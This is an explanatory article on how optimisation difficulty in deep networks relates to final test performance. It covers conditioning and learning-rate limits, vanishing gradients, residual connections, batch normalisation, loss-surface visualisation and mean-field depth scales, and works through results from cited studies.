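# Optimisation difficulty and final generalisation performance in deep networks

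## What makes a network hard to optimise?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for weights that make the function useful. Some networks, especially very deep ones, are harder to train than others, and the harder ones often perform worse on data not used in training. The difficulty is sometimes the cause, but a network can also train easily and still do badly on new data, and slow training can produce a good network if it continues for long enough. So the connection between optimisation difficulty and final performance depends on the kind of difficulty and on when training stops.

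### The parts of a training run

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) breaks a deep learning system into an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The architecture is the arrangement of layers, of which a deep network has many. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function called the activation function. Only part of the dataset, the training set, is used to determine the weights, and the rest is the test set. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that this split is needed because a network could memorise its training examples, so a perfect score on them would not guarantee anything about its performance on new ones.

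The objective is a loss, a number that is large when the network's outputs are far from the right answers. The training loss and test loss are its averages over the training set and the test set. In classification, the error is the share of wrong answers. Final performance here means test loss or test error when training stops.

The learning rule is nearly always some form of gradient descent. The gradient lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way downhill:

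new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. Computing the gradient over the whole training set takes a lot of computation, so in practice each step uses a minibatch, a small random sample of examples. One full pass through the training set is an epoch. The initialisation, or the set of weights where the search starts, is usually random with a chosen typical size, and it matters a great deal.

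A network is trainable if gradient descent can reduce its training loss to a low value in a feasible number of steps. Training speed is how fast that loss falls. Any comparison of speeds needs to specify whether they are measured per step or per unit of computation, because a larger network may need fewer steps than a small one and still use more computation.

### Slowness and instability in two dimensions

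Training goes badly in three ways. The training loss can stall at a high value. It can fall, but slowly. Or training can go well only within a narrow range of learning rates. A loss with just two weights is enough to show how slowness and instability are connected:

L(x, y) = ½(x² + 0.01y²)

The curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is 1 along x and 0.01 along y. With learning rate η, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by (1 − η) and y by (1 − 0.01η). At a learning rate of 1, x reaches its best value, zero, in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and needs about 460 steps to reach 1% of its starting value. From x = y = 1, the loss drops from 0.505 to 0.0049 at the first step and then falls slowly. On a plot with linear axes, the loss would look flat for hundreds of steps while y was still improving.

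A larger learning rate would speed up y, but x limits how large it can be. For gradient descent to be stable, η must stay below 2/(largest curvature), a limit of 2 here. At η = 2.1, each step multiplies x by −1.1, so x jumps across the minimum and lands 10% further away every time. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same limit with curvatures of 20 and 1, where a step size of 0.09 converges and 0.11 diverges.

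The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate, which slows progress along the flattest direction. The condition number, κ, measures this mismatch as the largest curvature divided by the smallest, and is 100 in the example. *Why Momentum Really Works*, an online article on gradient descent, derives the best learning rate for a quadratic and shows that each step then multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). For κ = 100 that factor is 0.98, and reducing the error to 1% of its initial value takes about 230 steps. For κ = 10,000 it takes about 23,000. Momentum, a variant of gradient descent that carries over part of the previous step, in effect replaces κ with its square root, which lowers the factor for κ = 100 from 0.98 to 0.82. Difficulty therefore depends on both the network and its optimiser, and a better optimiser can reduce it.

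Real networks have as many curvatures as weights, and the curvatures change during training. Cohen and colleagues tracked the largest curvature in networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. It tended to rise until it reached 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovered there or just above. On a true quadratic, training would have diverged, but here the loss fluctuated from step to step and kept falling over longer stretches. The current explanation, reviewed by Simon and colleagues, is that the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reports that in a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) several curvatures sat 5% to 14% above the limit without divergence. The quadratic rule therefore predicts the onset of instability well,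 but not what follows. Keeping far below the limit can also slow training. In one comparison by Cohen and colleagues, a step size small enough never to reach it needed 3,700 iterations, while a larger one needed 1,000.

The theory is simpler for very wide networks because a single matrix, the neural tangent kernel, governs their training. Its entries measure how similar the gradients of different training examples are. *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2020) measures trainability by this matrix's condition number, κ. The largest workable learning rate is about 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so the slowest component of the error decays at a rate proportional to 1/κ, and a network whose κ grows without bound becomes untrainable.

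### Narrow learning-rate ranges

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure this kind of difficulty in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*. They train the same model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and record the final validation loss (loss on held-out data) of each run. Learning-rate sensitivity is the average amount by which these losses exceed the lowest of the seven, with a run that diverges counted as if it had stayed at its starting loss. High sensitivity means that a badly chosen learning rate leads to a much higher final loss.

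In one study, transformers without a normalisation layer inside the attention mechanism diverged at high learning rates, and larger models began to diverge at lower rates. With the layer, a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to the learning rate still grew with model size, and it grew faster with added depth than with added width. Yet at the largest scale tested, the deeper model reached a lower validation loss than the wider one when the learning rate was well chosen.

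Such fixes sometimes work only in combination. In *Screening Is Enough* (2026), a 45-million-parameter transformer diverged at a learning rate of 1 with any one of three normalisation changes alone, but trained stably when a particular one of them was combined with either of the other two.

Comparing architectures at a single learning rate can therefore be misleading. An architecture that trains well over a narrower range of learning rates can perform worse simply because the chosen rate fell outside that range.

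### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Depth is the classic reason training stalls. The chain rule gives the gradient for a weight in an early layer as a product that includes a factor from every layer above it. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) illustrates this with a simplified network that has one neuron per layer, where each factor is a weight times the slope of the activation function. Because the factors multiply, small differences in their size compound with depth. Over fifty layers, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to about 0.005 of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by about 117.

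The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, makes vanishing gradients hard to avoid. In explaining why early layers stagnate, *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) notes that the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. With weights no larger than 1, ten sigmoid layers shrink the gradient to less than a millionth of its original size.

In a network of ordinary width, the factors are matrices, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) writes the gradient as their product. An exploding gradient produces updates so large that they ruin the weights. A vanishing gradient leaves the early layers close to their random initial state, and the later layers have to work with the output of those layers. Raising the learning rate does not fix this because, as with the directions in the two-weight example, a rate large enough to move the early layers would be far too large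 for the later ones.

The usual remedy is to choose the initialisation so that the typical factor is close to 1. The rectifier, an activation function that sets negative inputs to zero, discards about half of the signal at each layer, so the random weights have to be larger to compensate. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) derived an initialisation this way in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and trained extremely deep rectifier networks from scratch. Mean-field theory, which describes very wide random networks, generalises the idea by dividing initialisations into an ordered and a chaotic phase with a critical line between them. Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues (2025) have since extended the stability guarantees to networks with pruned or weakly correlated weights in *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks*. These results concern the start of training, but the factors also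 have to stay near 1 afterwards.

### Two routes to a bad result

The test error of any network splits into two terms:

test error = training error + (test error − training error)

The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Suppose two networks both misclassify 30% of test images. The first also misclassifies 28% of its training images, so it never fitted the data, and its gap is 2 points. The second makes no training errors, so its gap is 30 points. Better optimisation of the training loss might greatly reduce the first network's test error, but it can do little to reduce the second's.

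Optimisation difficulty raises the training error when a run stalls or ends too early. It can also affect the gap between training and test error. Many settings of a large network's weights usually fit the training set, and the path of training determines which one gradient descent reaches. Simon and colleagues note that learning rate and batch size alter this path and therefore performance on new data. A network that tolerates only small learning rates may therefore end at different weights even if it fits the training set perfectly.

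Slow optimisation can help generalisation. *Why Momentum Really Works* explains that in linear regression, the directions gradient descent fits last are also the most sensitive to noise in the data, so stopping early leaves much of the noise unfitted. Easy training also does not guarantee good generalisation. Xiao and colleagues identify large ranges of settings in which very wide, very deep networks can memorise the training set and completely fail to generalise.

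*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) points out a weakness in splitting test error into training error and the generalisation gap. Many modern networks reach almost zero training error, so the gap is almost equal to the test error and the split does not help explain it.

### Budgets and repeated data

Slow optimisation makes the result worse only when training is limited to a certain number of steps, so a claim that harder networks end up worse is incomplete unless it gives that number. In the two-weight example, after 100 steps at a learning rate of 1, the flat direction still has 37% of its initial error. If its curvature were 0.1 instead of 0.01, less than 0.003% would remain. Both losses have a minimum of zero, and after 1,000 steps the difference between them would hardly matter.

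How much slow training matters also depends on whether the data repeat. Nakkiran and colleagues compared training on 50,000 images for 100 epochs with training on 5 million images once, which takes the same number of steps. In one-pass training, every minibatch is new to the network, so the training loss measured just before each update is an estimate of the test loss, and the generalisation gap nearly vanishes. Final performance then depends almost entirely on how quickly the loss falls per training example.

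Training and validation loss can diverge over many epochs. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models repeatedly on fixed collections of 10 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Validation loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose while training loss kept falling, so reducing training loss faster is no advantage past that point.

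The change is gradual. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, estimate that a token seen in a second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of fresh ones after about four to ten epochs, and this takes longer in runs with more tokens per parameter. Training for two epochs is therefore still close to one-pass training, unlike training for twenty. The distinction increasingly matters for language models because available computation is growing faster than the supply of text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a shift towards many epochs on a fixed corpus.

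### Rank correlation

Much of the evidence on difficulty and performance comes from ranking the same networks in two ways, for instance by training speed and by test accuracy. Rank correlation measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 when they are identical to −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose four architectures are A, B, C and D from fastest to slowest, and B, A, C and D from most to least accurate. Of the six pairs, five are in the same order in both lists and one is reversed. Kendall's coefficient is the difference between these two counts divided by the number of pairs, (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's coefficient uses the differences in rank, which are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, so for four items the coefficient is 1 − 6 × 2/(4 × 15), or 0.8.

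If the accuracy order were A, B, D, C instead, both coefficients would be the same as before, but the fastest architecture would be the most accurate instead of the second most accurate. Neither coefficient reflects this difference, which is the one that matters to someone who uses training speed to choose a single architecture.

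## Do networks that are harder to optimise end up performing worse?

Networks that were harder to optimise usually performed worse in the experiments that made the link known, but for different reasons. Very deep networks without skip connections did badly mainly because they never fitted their training data. Networks without batch normalisation could fit the data and still do worse on new images. Adding skip connections or batch normalisation also changes more than the ease of training, so these results do not by themselves show that optimisation difficulty causes poor performance.

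### Activation functions and initialisation

Before 2006, researchers had little success in training networks with many layers, and the methods that later worked relied on special initialisation or training schemes. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) investigated why plain gradient descent from random weights did so badly. They trained networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and compared the sigmoid with two activation functions that are symmetric around zero, the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the softsign. The softsign levels off more gradually than tanh.

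The usual initialisation drew each weight uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. Each weight then has variance 1/(3n), and each unit sums n weighted inputs, so the signal's variance falls to a third at each layer while the layers are nearly linear. After four layers, it is 1/81 of its original value. The gradient shrinks in the same way during backpropagation. Glorot and Bengio instead drew weights uniformly between −√6/√(n + n′) and √6/√(n + n′), where n′ is the number of units in the current layer. When layers have equal width, this keeps the variances of the signal and the gradient constant.

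The effect was largest on a synthetic dataset of simple shapes. With five hidden layers, the new initialisation cut the test error of tanh networks from 27.15% to 15.60%. Sigmoid networks had an error of 82.61%, compared with 89% for random guessing among the nine classes. Early in training, the outputs of their last hidden layer fell to nearly zero, where the sigmoid is almost flat and passes back very little gradient. A network with four hidden layers slowly recovered from about epoch 100, but one with five never recovered.

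The program that made the shapes could produce as many training images as needed, so there was almost no generalisation gap and the differences came from fitting. The new initialisation helped less on fixed datasets. It lowered the test error of tanh networks from 1.76% to 1.64% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 55.9% to 52.92% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Glorot and Bengio report only test errors on these datasets, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better fitting.

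### The degradation problem

By 2015, better initialisation and batch normalisation had made it possible to train networks with tens of layers. He, Zhang and colleagues, who had also developed the rectifier initialisation, then found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) that adding layers could still make a network worse. They trained plain networks, which just stack layers, on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. The 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of the validation images and the 34-layer network 28.54%. The deeper network also had the higher training error throughout training, so overfitting was not the reason. They called this the degradation problem.

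*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that the puzzle is why a larger model would have higher training error, since extra weights should make the data easier to fit. Worse performance on new data would not be surprising. A deeper network can do at least as well as a trained shallow one if it copies the shallow network's layers and its added layers pass their input on unchanged. Good weights therefore exist, but gradient descent fails to find them. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame, because their plain networks used batch normalisation and had gradients of a healthy size. Training for three times as many steps did not solve the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly, but left the cause open.

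Their remedy was the residual connection, or skip connection, which adds the input of a small group of layers to its output:

y = F(x) + x

With a skip connection, the layers have to learn only how the output should differ from the input. If the best output is the unchanged input, gradient descent just needs to push their weights towards zero. Skip connections add no weights, so the plain and residual networks were the same size. The deeper plain network had done worse than the shallower one, but the residual network's validation error fell from 27.88% with 18 layers to 25.03% with 34. The 34-layer residual network also had a considerably lower training error than the 34-layer plain network, so the improvement came from fitting the training data better.

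The 18-layer residual network trained faster than the plain one, but the two finished within 0.06 points of each other. Slower training did no lasting harm at this depth, where the plain network still had time to converge.

On CIFAR-10, the training error of plain networks rose with depth, and at 110 layers their error was above 60%. Residual networks improved with depth, from 8.75% test error at 20 layers to 6.43% at 110. He and colleagues then trained a residual network with 1,202 layers. It fitted the training data easily, with an error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, so the loss of performance came entirely from a larger generalisation gap. They attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights and the dataset only 50,000 training images.

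### Pictures of the loss surface

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, tried to show what skip connections do to the loss. They took the weights θ* of a trained network, chose two random directions δ and η, and plotted the loss on the plane through them:

f(α, β) = L(θ* + αδ + βη)

Such plots can mislead because the scale of the weights is partly arbitrary. In a network of rectifiers, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged but changes how steep the loss surface looks. Li and colleagues therefore rescaled each random direction to match the size of the network's filters, the small groups of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image.

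With 20 layers, the loss surface was a smooth bowl whether or not the network had skip connections. At 56 and 110 layers, networks without skip connections had steep, irregular surfaces, and over large regions the gradient did not point towards the minimum. Adding skip connections to the 110-layer network made its surface almost the same shape as at 20 layers. Widening the layers also smoothed the surface. Networks with smoother surfaces had lower test error, but much of the difference was in how well they fit the training data. The 110-layer network misclassified 8.7% of its training images and 16.4% of its test images without skip connections, compared with 0.04% and 5.8% with them.

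A plane shows very little of a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. A surface that looks convex, or bowl-shaped, may still curve downwards in some directions, because the curvature in a random plane averages over many directions. Li and colleagues computed the most negative and most positive curvatures at each point and found only weak negative curvature where the plots looked convex. The plots are also limited as evidence about causes because they are centred on the weights where training ended, so an irregular surface could partly reflect a run that ended in a bad place.

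### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation keeps the outputs of each layer on a fixed scale during training. For each unit or channel, it subtracts the minibatch mean and divides by the standard deviation, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced it in 2015 to reduce what they called internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's inputs as earlier layers are updated. They thought this change made it harder for each layer to learn.

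In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalisation helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. After each normalisation layer, they added random noise whose mean and variance changed at every step, so the next layer's inputs shifted constantly. The network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and better than one with no normalisation, even though the unnormalised network's inputs were more stable. The same noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all.

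They proposed that batch normalisation helps by making the loss smoother, so that the gradient at one point remains a good guide over a longer step. Part of their argument is a bound on the gradient. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to one unit's outputs on the m examples of a minibatch, and let ĝ be the same gradient in a network with batch normalisation. With ŷ for the normalised outputs and σ for the standard deviation before normalisation,

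‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − ⟨1, g⟩²/m − ⟨g, ŷ⟩²/m)

The two subtracted terms are the parts of the gradient that would shift all the outputs equally or scale them all by the same factor. Normalisation cancels these changes, so they no longer affect the loss. The factor in front shrinks the gradient further when σ is larger than γ, and Santurkar and colleagues report that σ tends to be large in practice.

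This explains faster training better than it explains better final performance. In their main test case, VGG, a plain convolutional network, reached 83% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation and 80% without. They say the network can fit the training set well, and they trained it until training accuracy levelled off, so most of the 3-point difference is probably in how well the network generalises rather than how well it fits the training set. They suggest that a smoother loss may lead training to flatter minima that generalise better, but they did not test this.

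In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of the learning rate by training a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. With batch normalisation, the network trained in 165 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1. Without it, the network needed a rate of 0.0001 and about 2,400 epochs, and its final accuracy was still lower. The key run combined batch normalisation with the smaller rate. That network did no better on test images than the unnormalised one, and the gap between its training and test accuracy was much larger than at 0.1. A rate of 0.003 gave results in between.

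Most of the benefit of batch normalisation came from the larger steps it permits. Without it, the activations in this network grew with depth, and a large step made them explode. Normalising only the output of the last residual block allowed a learning rate of 0.03 and gave 90.1% accuracy, about two-thirds of the full improvement. Bjorck and colleagues argue that large steps help on new data because they increase the noise from minibatch sampling, which keeps training out of sharp minima. The noise in each step has an expected squared size of at most η²C/B, where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and C measures how much the gradients of single examples vary.

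Other normalisation methods also did badly at small learning rates. Group normalisation, which averages over groups of channels instead of the minibatch, gave 93.12% accuracy at a learning rate of 0.1 and 84.51% at 0.0001. But a larger rate did not always improve accuracy, as layer normalisation gave 91.68% at 0.01 and 85.40% at 0.1.

The learning rate may not account for everything. Santurkar and colleagues used a default rate of 0.1 for VGG, and the unnormalised network could train at that rate, so larger steps do not obviously explain its lower accuracy. Batch normalisation may also limit overfitting directly, as a regulariser. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, show that for a simple one-layer block it is equivalent to normalising with fixed statistics plus a penalty on γ. According to *Batch Normalization Explained* (Balestriero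 and Baraniuk, 2022), random variation between minibatches widens the margin between training examples and the decision boundary, and normalisation fits the network's geometry to the data even when the weights are random. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the faster training to a different effect, in which batch normalisation lets gradient descent adjust the length and direction of the weights separately.

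### Harder to train or badly tuned?

The final errors that Li and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 networks show how much a comparison of architectures can depend on the learning rate. They report errors for the 56-layer network without skips at two learning rates.

| Layers | Skip connections | Initial learning rate | Training error (%) | Test error (%) | Generalisation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
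| 20 | yes | 0.1 | 0.29 | 7.37 | 7.08 |
| 20 | no | 0.1 | 0.56 | 8.18 | 7.62 |
| 56 | yes | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5.89 | 5.84 |
| 56 | no | 0.1 | 6.49 | 13.31 | 6.82 |
| 56 | no | 0.01 | 0.70 | 10.83 | 10.13 |
| 110 | yes | 0.1 | 0.04 | 5.79 | 5.75 |
| 110 | no | 0.01 | 8.73 | 16.44 | 7.71 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the 56-layer plain network clearly looks like a case of degradation. Its test error is 7.4 points higher than the residual network's, and 6.4 points of that difference are in training error. At 0.01, its training error is nearly as low as the 20-layer plain network's. Its test error is still 4.9 points higher than the residual network's, but most of that difference, 4.3 points, is now in the generalisation gap rather than in training error.

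He and colleagues also started their plain networks at a learning rate of 0.1, which may have suited only the residual networks and caused some of the degradation they saw at 56 layers. The learning rate probably does not explain all of the degradation, because the plain network fitted poorly at 110 layers even at 0.01, and Li and colleagues could not train a 156-layer one at any rate they tried. Later work has trained very deep plain networks by other means, such as better initialisation. *Peeking Behind the Curtains of Residual Learning* (2024) proposes that they are trainable if every layer passes on enough information about the input.

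The table does not include a residual network trained at a learning rate of 0.01. Without that run, we cannot tell whether the plain network's wide gap came from the missing skip connections or from the small learning rate. In experiments by Bjorck and colleagues, a small learning rate widened the gap by itself.

When larger learning rates make training diverge, the need for a small one is part of what makes a network hard to optimise, and it is a real cause of the worse result. The network was merely badly tuned if a larger rate would have worked and nobody tried it. Bjorck and colleagues searched over six learning rates, and their unnormalised network needed one of the smallest, which suggests that its difficulty was real. Glorot and Bengio also tuned the learning rate separately for each model, so poor tuning probably does not explain why their sigmoid networks failed.

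Tuning matters less for some architectures than for others. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) proves that a network with batch normalisation converges at a fixed learning rate essentially as fast as it would with a carefully chosen one. A comparison between networks with and without batch normalisation is therefore likely to favour the normalised network if there is little tuning.

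### What else a skip connection changes

Two architectures may favour different functions even when both are perfectly tuned. Many comparisons also change several things at once. *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities* (2026) could not attribute its results to residual connections, because its residual network also had batch normalisation and more convolutional layers than the alternatives.

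*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (Yu and Tomasi, 2019) compares plain and residual networks more cleanly by removing batch normalisation and letting each skip connection span a single layer. Such a layer computes Wx + x, which equals (W + I)x, where I is the identity matrix. A plain layer with weights W + I computes the same thing, so the two kinds of network can represent the same functions. In this simplified setting, they also train identically if the plain network starts from the shifted weights and any penalty on large weights is shifted to match.

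The starting point made a large difference. With 20 layers, test error was 12.6% for plain networks and 11.3% for residual networks. With 44 layers, it was 22.1% for plain networks and 11.8% for residual networks. Expressive power cannot explain the gap, since both kinds of network can represent the same functions. Better fitting of the training data does not fully explain it either, because the residual networks had lower test error at the same training loss. He et al. had seen no advantage from skips across a single layer, but their networks used batch normalisation, which may already have supplied some of the benefit.

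Yu and Tomasi suggest that residual networks generalise better because small changes to their weights disturb the output less. In full-sized 20-layer networks, Yu and Tomasi's measure of this stability was 0.20 for a residual block and 0.00000027 for a plain one. But Li and colleagues found that test error differed by only 0.8 points between residual and plain networks of that depth, so the measure is a poor predictor of the size of the benefit.

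Theoretical results for idealised networks differ on how much skip connections change which functions a network favours. *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?* (2020) shows that as width and depth both go to infinity, the functions associated with the neural tangent kernel of plain networks become impossible to learn, while those of residual networks remain learnable. In *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, Boix-Adsera (2025) finds that, with suitable settings, very deep networks of both kinds favour functions that can compress their input to a few dimensions without losing what the output needs.

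An intervention meant to make training easier can also change how much a network overfits. *Training the Untrainable* (2024) trains a difficult network to match the internal representations of a guide network. This improved validation accuracy by 5 to 10%, with a better fit to the training data and less overfitting. The guide often worked best when it was untrained, so in those cases the benefit came from its architecture rather than anything it had learned.

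The scale of each block's output relative to its skip connection also matters. In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn (2025) multiply each block's output by a factor λ before adding it to the input. A signal can pass through or around each of n blocks, which gives 2ⁿ possible paths. If all the paths carried equal signals that added up, 100 blocks would multiply the signal by 2¹⁰⁰ with λ = 1, but only by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, with λ = 1/100. This growth is why very deep residual networks have usually needed normalisation. Setting λ to 1/n limits it, which let Dherin and Munn train thousands of layers without normalisation.

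Huang, Sun and Wu (2026), in *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, use similar scaling, shrinking each block's contribution in proportion to depth, and derive a bound on the generalisation gap whose main term does not grow with the number of layers. In practice, though, λ = 1/n gave lower test accuracy than normalised networks. Dherin and Munn recovered most or all of the difference with the larger value 1/√n, although training was stable with both values.

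## How does mean-field theory predict which networks can be trained?

Mean-field theory calculates how many layers signals and gradients can travel through in a very wide network before training begins. It predicts that gradient descent can train the network only if its depth is at most a few times this number, which depends on the initialisation. Experiments agree well with this prediction for fully connected networks, where every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The prediction covers only whether the network can fit the training data, so a network that meets the depth condition can still generalise badly.

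### Signals in a wide random layer

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out what happens to an input as it passes through many random layers of N neurons. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, its bias. The total is its pre-activation, z, to which it then applies the activation function φ:

z_i = Σ_j W_ij φ(z_j) + b_i

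Here the z_j are the pre-activations in the previous layer. The weights are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and variance σ_w²/N, and the biases are Gaussian with variance σ_b².

A pre-activation is therefore a sum of many independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is close to Gaussian when N is large, whatever the shape of φ. Its mean is zero, so its variance q describes it completely. Each neuron in the previous layer contributes (σ_w²/N) × φ(z_j)² to this variance, and the contributions add up to σ_w² times the average of φ² over the layer. In a very wide layer, that average equals its expected value. The variance in layer l then determines the variance in layer l + 1:

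qₗ₊₁ = σ_w² E[φ(√qₗ ζ)²] + σ_b²

E is the average over a standard Gaussian variable ζ. The name "mean-field" comes from this step, which replaces the details of individual neurons with an average.

For the tanh activation function, the variance settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers. If there are no biases and σ_w² is below 1, the signal shrinks to zero, so q* is zero. If the bias variance is above zero, q* is positive and does not depend on the size of the input. Simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer closely matched these predictions.

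A network also has to keep different inputs apart, because it cannot learn to classify them if its last layer looks the same for all of them. Let c be the correlation between the pre-activations that two inputs produce, which is 1 when they are identical. Once both variances have settled at q*, the correlation follows a second recursion:

cₗ₊₁ = (σ_w² E[φ(u)φ(v)] + σ_b²) / q*

where u and v are Gaussian variables with variance q* and correlation cₗ. If c is 1, then u equals v, the expression in brackets equals q*, and c stays at 1. This has to be true, since identical inputs give identical outputs. What matters for training is whether inputs that are only similar become more alike with depth or less.

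### Order, chaos and the critical line

Suppose the pre-activations of two similar inputs differ by a small amount δ_j at neuron j. After the activation function, they differ by about φ′(z_j)δ_j, where φ′ is the slope of φ. The biases are the same for both inputs and cancel. From one layer to the next, the average squared difference is therefore multiplied by

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* ζ)²]

χ₁ is also the slope of the correlation recursion at c = 1. In the ordered phase, χ₁ is below 1, and similar inputs become more alike at every layer until all inputs look the same. In the chaotic phase, χ₁ is above 1, and similar inputs move apart until their correlation reaches another fixed point, c* < 1. The critical line, or edge of chaos, is the set of σ_w² and σ_b² values for which χ₁ is exactly 1.

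The rectifier has slope 1 for half of its inputs and slope 0 for the other half, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) points out that the rectifier's critical line is a single point, with σ_w² = 2 and no biases. This is the weight variance that He and colleagues derived for rectifier networks.

The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 for large inputs. The critical line for tanh networks starts at σ_w² = 1 with no biases and reaches σ_w² = 2 at a bias variance of 0.104. Larger biases push more neurons onto the flat parts of tanh, so the weights have to be larger to compensate. The initialisation that Glorot and Bengio criticised corresponds to σ_w² = 1/3. In a tanh network without biases, this gives χ₁ = 1/3, the same factor by which their signals shrank at each layer.

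Poole and colleagues mainly studied what chaotic networks can represent. They showed that these networks bend a simple curve of inputs, such as a circle, into a shape whose curvature grows exponentially with depth. Chaotic networks can therefore compute very complicated functions, but their gradients make them hard to train.

### The depth scale

In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs, 1 − c, eventually shrinks by a factor of χ₁ per layer. After l layers, the factor is χ₁ˡ, which can also be written as e^(−l/ξ) with

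ξ = −1/ln χ₁

This is the depth scale, the number of layers over which the difference falls to 1/e (about 37%) of its value. It is about 9.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and 99.5 layers for χ₁ = 0.99, and it grows without limit as χ₁ approaches 1. In the chaotic phase, the correlation approaches c* similarly, but the depth scale depends on the slope of the recursion at c* instead of at 1.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, showed that χ₁ also controls gradients. Backpropagation sends the gradient back through the same weights and slopes, so in a network of constant width its average squared size also changes by a factor of χ₁ per layer. Over fifty layers, the squared size changes by a factor of about 0.005 when χ₁ is 0.9 and 117 when χ₁ is 1.1. The gradient's size changes by the square roots of these factors, about 0.07 and 11. Gradients therefore vanish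 in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic phase.

This derivation assumes that the weights in the backward pass are independent of those in the forward pass, although they are the same weights. The approximation seems to cause little error. In random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons each, gradients computed on handwritten digits grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates. The largest deviations were near the critical line, mostly because the networks were not infinitely wide.

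An infinite depth scale does not mean that nothing fades. On the critical line, the exponential decay gives way to a much slower one. According to Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, the difference ε = 1 − c between two inputs follows

εₗ = ε₀ / (1 + κε₀l)

for smooth activation functions, where κ is larger when the signal reaches the curved parts of φ. With κ = 0.02, two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 would have a correlation of about 0.75 after 96 layers. With χ₁ = 0.9, the difference between them would have shrunk to roughly 0.00002.

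### Do the predicted depths match?

Schoenholz and colleagues tested the theory on fully connected tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers. They varied σ_w² from 1 to 4, kept σ_b² at 0.05, and trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with two optimisers. They plotted training accuracy against depth and weight variance, and compared these plots with the calculated depth scale.

Networks trained when their depth was no more than about six times the depth scale. This would allow roughly 57 layers for χ₁ = 0.9 and about 600 for χ₁ = 0.99. The factor of six comes from the experiments, not from the theory. It means training can still succeed when the difference between inputs has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, or about 400.

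The same limit fitted both datasets and both optimisers. It also fitted MNIST runs of both 200 and 14,000 steps, so networks beyond it were more than slightly slower to train. Exponential decay would explain this, because each additional depth scale weakens the signal by another factor of e, and a moderately longer run cannot make up for that. Within the trainable region, networks closer to the critical line trained faster.

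The learning rate in these experiments depended on depth but not on the weight variance, so some networks that failed might have trained at another rate. Comparisons of plain and residual networks have the same problem.

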